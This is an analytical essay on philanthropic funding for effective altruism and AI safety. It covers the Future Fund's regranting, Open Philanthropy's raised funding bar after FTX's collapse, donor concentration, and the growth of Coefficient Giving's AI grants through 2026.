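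The Future Fund had the better design for independence. The philosopher David Thorstad criticized Open Philanthropy for using only its own staff as judges, arguing that like-minded groups tend to reinforce their own views. Schukraft replied that outside judges would struggle to represent the views the contest was meant to change, and that Open Philanthropy was also working directly with people who disagreed with it about AI risk. Thorstad's worry is serious, and a panel like the Future Fund's superforecasters would have addressed part of it while leaving the main decision to staff.

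Schukraft also gave a $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which he called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The tournament had run from June to October 2022 without Open Philanthropy's funding. The challenge he rated highest therefore came from outside the essay contest, which is a reason to doubt that essay prizes of any size are the best way to find strong challenges. The Future Fund never judged its entries, so nobody knows whether its much larger prizes would have produced something better.

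### Criticisms of the Future Fund and the replies

By May 2022 people in effective altruism were worried that the movement had begun to spend too freely. Beckstead called concerns about hasty and poorly supervised spending reasonable, but rejected the idea that his team's procedure was "YOLO #sendit". He pointed to the team's screening, its regrantors and the more than a dozen outside advisers it often consulted, and said Open Philanthropy staff had helped a lot. He also wrote that the fund had done little community-building and was not the main funder of the spending people were complaining about.

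The last point is hard to reconcile with the June update, in which effective altruism was the fund's largest area. Some of the grants in that area may have come after Beckstead's post, and not all of them would count as community-building. His defence of the process is more convincing, because the steps he listed are specific and the fund did turn down most applicants.

The rejection rate is weaker evidence. One commenter found it reassuring that the fund had rejected over 95% of applications. Another replied that such rates depend on who applies, citing a Walmart in Washington that had reportedly rejected 97.4% of job applicants in 2014. The fund said that most applications had little to do with its goals and were easy to reject.

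Rejected applicants complained that they got no feedback. Beckstead answered that writing feedback for more than 1,600 people would significantly reduce what the fund could do that year, and that a few badly worded replies could lead to threats of lawsuits or attacks on Twitter. Bankman-Fried said it was impossible to give constructive feedback on thousands of applications. Ferenc Huszár, a commenter, doubted that a fund could judge so many applications well enough to give away $100 million or more and still be unable to tell applicants anything about its reasons.

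The best suggestion came from John Maxwell, who had worked at TripleByte, a company that assessed software engineers. TripleByte's interviewers ticked boxes, and each box added a prewritten piece of advice to the candidate's email. Maxwell estimated that this took about 30 seconds per person. At that rate, feedback for the Future Fund's rejected applicants would have taken about 14 hours, plus the time to write the advice. Detailed personal feedback would have taken far longer, as Beckstead said, but the fund could probably have managed something this basic.

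Open Philanthropy's process took more of applicants' time than the Future Fund's, and Open Philanthropy sometimes paid them for it. Its *Grant investigation policy* allowed some teams to pay a rejected group up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours it had spent on the investigation, and up to $250 for each further hour.

Conflicts of interest were a problem for both funders. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) allowed regrantors to fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict, and said that a diverse network made a regrantor more effective. In 2016 Karnofsky, who lived with friends from effective altruism, had similarly argued that Open Philanthropy would lose some of its best ideas if it barred such people from advising him or seeking grants. He promised to disclose connections to decision-makers and to seek the views of staff who had none.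 But in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with grantees.

The public therefore had to trust each funder's internal controls. The Future Fund's were probably weaker, because they relied on part-time regrantors to report their own conflicts of interest, and outsiders who might have spotted an unreported one didn't know who the regrantors were.

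In a November 2026 discussion of FTX regranting, Young passed on reports that groups of friends had performed for regrantors. He had also heard at least one story of a regrantor funding people they found attractive. These are second-hand accounts without names. If they are right, keeping regrantors' names private did not prevent the social pressure it was meant to avoid, and it kept the public from checking for favouritism. Chen respected the reasons for the secrecy but thought that it "maybe didn't really work".

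### Regranting after the Future Fund

Chen's organisation, Manifund, launched its own regranting programme in 2023 with about $2 million, and credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model. It names its regrantors and publishes their grants, often with their reasons. By 2026 it had spent $5.2 million on regranting, including $2 million that 13 regrantors gave away in 2025. That total is much smaller than the $31 million the Future Fund regranted in its first few months.

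Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* offers some evidence that regranting can work. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Manifund calculates that its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its whole regranting budget to date.

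That is a good sign that the regrantors spotted a promising group early. But the calculation measures the value of research by how much another funder later paid for it, not by whether it made AI safer, and Manifund was raising money when it published the figure. The calculation also uses Coefficient Giving's funding decisions to measure success, although regranting is supposed to find projects that large funders miss.

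Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* also includes Aschenbrenner, a past Manifund regrantor, and Balwit, now chief of staff at Anthropic, who both used to work at the Future Fund. Not everyone on the list had agreed to take part.

In September 2026, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and "Carol", 2026) revealed that Carol was Ellison, a Future Fund donor who had served a prison sentence for her part in the FTX fraud. She had worked at Manifund for two months under the pseudonym. Chen wrote that she had already found errors in Manifund's financial records and deserved a second chance, and apologized for the lapse in transparency. One commenter called it "truly terrible judgment" that could also damage other organisations.

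Young started his discussion because he thought the freewheeling regranting of 2022 might be returning. One new platform, Lightcone Commons, pays outside evaluators 2% of the money they recommend and expected to arrange about $20 million of grants in its first round. Unlike the Future Fund's regrantors, its evaluators only advise donors, who keep full control of their money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Moskovitz among the platform's first funders.

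## How Open Philanthropy changed its funding bar and strategy

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments on 10 November 2022, before deciding how far to raise its funding bar. Karnofsky had given three reasons for a higher bar, but only one resulted from FTX's collapse: the needs of grantees left without funding. Open Philanthropy's reduced capital and the growth of the longtermist field would have raised the bar anyway, though perhaps less sharply.

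### The pause and the stranded grantees

During the pause, Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments and paid for whatever its core grantees needed to avoid damaging disruption. It also kept making some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear the new bar. Its calls for applications stayed open, but staff mostly stopped evaluating submissions. Karnofsky expected many applicants to wait about a month and still get a grant within three months. The pause ended around the turn of the year, as Karnofsky (2023) reported on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

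Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked in its longtermist areas. Some had never received the money the fund had promised them, while others had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or customers. Applicants filled out a short form, mainly with material they had already sent to the Future Fund. Staff applied the same standard as for any other longtermist grant, with some allowance for stability and continuity, and warned that they might reject a sizeable share of applications.

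Some grantees feared clawbacks, in which a bankruptcy estate recovers money that a company has already paid out. One forum user suggested that Open Philanthropy guarantee to cover any clawbacks. Its staff did not expect to offer that, but encouraged worried grantees to apply anyway. Another user thought a guarantee might backfire, because creditors who would not sue a student with no money might do so if a wealthy funder had agreed to pay.

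By March 2024, when it last updated the figure, Open Philanthropy had recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers. This is only part of its support for Future Fund grantees, because grants to organisations are listed on other pages.

### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

The leader of each longtermist team first ranked nearly all the grants the team had made over the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders. The exercise also covered some grants by FTX-linked funders. The basic test was which of two grants Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one. Rankers used rough estimates of impact and their own intuitions. They could also split a grant, because the first million dollars given to a project often does more good than the next million.

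To find a yearly budget that Open Philanthropy could sustain, Karnofsky then estimated how much it could spend each year if it used up its longtermist capital over 20 to 50 years. He assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of all the money available to Open Philanthropy, having received about 30% up to the end of 2022.

The calculation works like a mortgage in reverse. If a funder has capital *C*, earns a real return *r* each year and wants to spend the same amount every year for *n* years, it can spend

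*C* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

A $1 billion fund earning a 5% return could spend about $80 million a year for 20 years or about $55 million a year for 50. The investments would earn $50 million in the first year, so the 20-year budget would reduce the capital by $30 million that year and the 50-year budget by only $5 million. A budget of $50 million a year would last forever. Karnofsky therefore thought the choice between 20 and 50 years made no huge difference to annual spending, although the shorter plan allows almost 50% more.

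Finally, he divided the ranked grants into tiers, with the best in tier 1, and compared the cost of stopping at different tiers. Open Philanthropy decided, with "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. It would also fund tier 5 grants that did not take too long to investigate, though it might later stop funding that tier. To judge a new proposal, staff would ask whether it was at least as good value as the weaker tier 4 grants they already knew.

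Measured in dollars, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have cleared the new bar, and he stressed that the remaining 45% were not bad grants.

Haydn Belfield, commenting under the post, counted 142 longtermist grants in the period, worth about $235 million. By his count, around $129 million would have passed. But the ten largest grants made up more than half of the total, and one of them, $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accounted for about 17%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how a few large grants ranked, and are a poor guide to a typical small applicant's chances.

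Karnofsky nonetheless expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because many more good projects now lacked a funder. If 55% of the money in a batch of proposals clears the bar, the batch has to grow by about 80% for spending to stay level, assuming the new proposals are as good as the old ones. That much growth was plausible because the Future Fund had committed over $160 million in six months, about as much as Open Philanthropy's longtermist programmes gave in a year on Belfield's count. Karnofsky also estimated that spending could roughly double before it was on course to exhaust the capital in about 20 years.

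FTX's collapse was only one cause of the 45% rise in the bar. He did not say how much each cause contributed, and the collapse's share cannot be calculated from what he published.

### Arguments over the higher bar

One commenter on the November statement wanted Open Philanthropy to raise its longtermist spending considerably for about a year. Another argued that extra funding should do an unusual amount of good, because FTX's grants had lost their money but the talent, ideas and vetting behind them remained. They suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of its grants it was most enthusiastic about, then planning to fund those.

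A critic replied that an FTX grant did not prove that a project deserved another grant. With technology shares down and a recession possible, the critic argued, some projects might never find a new funder, and funding mediocre ones for years would take money from better uses. The critic preferred exit grants of about three months to help people move on.

Open Philanthropy ranked FTX-linked grants against its own instead of assuming that the stranded projects were good or dismissing them. But it could not use the ranking to decide how fast to spend. Karnofsky agreed that the ideal method would be to estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant and fund anything better than the last grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. He had seen several attempts at this and did not trust the results enough to act on them. He had no good answer when Benjamin Todd asked whether the weakest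 grant was now two or three times as valuable as before.

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea thought that spending the AI money over even 20 years was too slow if transformative AI might arrive much sooner, and suggested considering 5 to 10 years. For each $1 billion, annual spending would be about $230 million over 5 years or $130 million over 10, instead of $80 million over 20. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy might want money in reserve for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to fund. He added that even a 10–25% chance of transformative AI taking longer was some reason not to spend everything early. He had also looked at the grants ranked below the bar and did not think they were strong enough to justify faster spending, though he allowed that this could change.

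Readers also asked Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers. The commenter weeatquince, who was involved with Charity Entrepreneurship, argued that founders would then know what they had to beat, other funders could fill the gaps and outsiders could criticise the judgements. Aleks_K replied that people would treat a grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation, without seeing most of the information behind the rating. Another reader noted that staff had made the list quickly to find a cut-off, so a grant might easily belong one tier higher or lower.

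Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone offered to have their organisations' tiers made public. Jonas Vollmer of the Atlas Fellowship did too, then withdrew the offer because he expected readers to misinterpret the tiers. Another commenter jokingly volunteered any organisation he might found in future, "but only if the tier is pretty good". A voluntary list would probably leave out the low tiers that readers most needed to see. Telling each grantee its tier in private would have avoided most of these problems, though it would have taken staff time and probably started some arguments. Wildeford believed that Open Philanthropy did not do this.

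### Reliance on one donor

In 2023 Open Philanthropy began to separate itself from EA Funds, which collects donations and makes mostly small grants. The chairs of EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund and EA Infrastructure Fund also worked at Open Philanthropy, and their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent organisation. Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year. The head of EA Funds wrote that both organisations had become keener on having a visibly independent grantmaker since the Future Fund shut down.

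Both chairs agreed to step down, and Zabel stopped overseeing EA Funds. Instead of a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million for each fund over six months. The match gave other donors more influence over how much Open Philanthropy paid, but it still left the funds short. The Long-Term Future Fund thought it could spend $1 million a month well but expected to receive only $360,000, including the match. It had made about $10 million in grants in 2022, but independence from Open Philanthropy did not make it a second large funder. In 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put its giving at only about $3 million and described it as in transition.

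In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of smaller causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and to stop entering new ones by default. For example, it would not fund research on whether digital minds matter morally. Berger apologised to the affected grantees and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks. He also said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that used up Good Ventures' limited bandwidth. This bar was meant to conserve the donors' time and their willingness to defend a grant, rather than money as in 2023.

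In the discussion that followed, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund his efforts to bring in other donors and had discouraged them. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He wrote that FTX's arrival had made it feel as though the field was getting a variety of funders, and that he had become fixated on the subject again once FTX was gone. This does not directly connect FTX's collapse to his choice of which causes to leave. About that choice, he wrote that nearly every cause took some of his limited energy, and that he found it harder to spend on causes where he lacked conviction.

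In October 2025, Good Ventures became open again to grants on digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. By then, Open Philanthropy was also looking for other donors. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it estimated that it could usually offer them opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Some were projects Good Ventures had chosen not to support, and others were policy groups that needed a range of funders to be credible. Money from other donors more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Since the organisation directed over $1 billion that year, the great majority must still have come from Good Ventures.

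### Larger AI grants in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to see how much advances in AI were raising the value of technical safety research. Early in 2025 it tried to catch up with an open call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), setting aside roughly $40 million over five months and asking applicants for only 300 words at first. The technical team gave more than three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, across more than 200 grants.

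| Year | Technical AI safety alone | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46M | $168M |
| 2025 | $157M | $351M |
| 2026 | No figure published | Over $1B expected |

The wider totals come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. This growth was faster than Berger had suggested in March, when he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because his teams might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money later.

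Oehlsen explained the hurry by saying that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and that a large amount of new philanthropic money might follow. She did not mention FTX. In 2023 the organisation had resisted planning its budget around short timelines, but it now has a team, led by Zabel, working out what to do if they prove correct.

Coefficient Giving's record $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), the group gets a base of $108 million and another $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so the grant has created another organisation that depends on the same donors. Making the $52 million conditional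 limits Coefficient Giving's losses if the group grows badly, but the base alone is more than half of what the Future Fund committed to all its grantees.

Grants to older grantees have grown too. Redwood Research, which got $10.7 million over 18 months in 2022, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving has simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides its investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman is founding an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

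Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a numerical bar for AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient Giving generally aims, across its causes, for each dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But AI safety grantmakers rely less on such estimates and more on rules of thumb, colleagues' views and the results of similar grants. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so it is well informed but hardly independent.

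Staff time now seems to limit AI grants more than money does. Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new hire would direct at least $30 million in their first year. He wrote that with one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this, naming five established groups that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that good groups could have funding gaps because they wanted other funders, because the extra work fell below the funding bar, or because staff had no time to reassess them.

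His answer is plausible, but it means that a group's unfilled budget is no longer good evidence that Coefficient Giving thinks poorly of its work. Staff time was already a factor in the 2023 bar, under which a tier 5 grant qualified only if it was easy to investigate. Staff time now matters enough that Oehlsen expects to keep turning down good proposals in order to concentrate on the most important bets.

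### New founders and Anthropic's money

Many of the projects Coefficient Giving most wants to fund do not exist yet. In December 2025 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2025), asked for leads in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, because funders were receiving few promising applications for the work they thought most necessary. Coefficient Giving followed this in September 2026 with Project Tailwind, a public call for founders. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

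The Future Fund had also planned to recruit founders for projects it wanted to see, but it closed before it could test the plan properly. Project Tailwind relies less than the Future Fund's open call did on people finding an application form. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, direct outreach and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. It is too early to know whether these will reach people the open call missed.

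New donors may soon pay for much of this growth. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In September, before the listing, Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all causes and assumes both companies go public and donors spend 10% of their assets a year. Berger said he had basically no idea how much of it would reach Coefficient Giving, which was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

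Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A fall in AI shares could cut the budgets of the groups that check the companies' work. This concern applies more to future funding than to current grants, most of which Good Ventures pays for.

One forum user had earlier compared the expected windfall with the Future Fund, but noted that Anthropic is not FTX. The user recalled that many people left jobs in 2022 to start AI safety organisations, then faced a much higher funding bar when the money disappeared a few months later. Coefficient Giving is now encouraging its grantees to expand, partly to prepare for new donors. If those donors give less than it hopes, the enlarged organisations will compete for Good Ventures' money, and Coefficient Giving may have to raise its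 bar again. These grantees would have more warning than the Future Fund's did, because Coefficient Giving is paying for the expansion with money from its existing donors.
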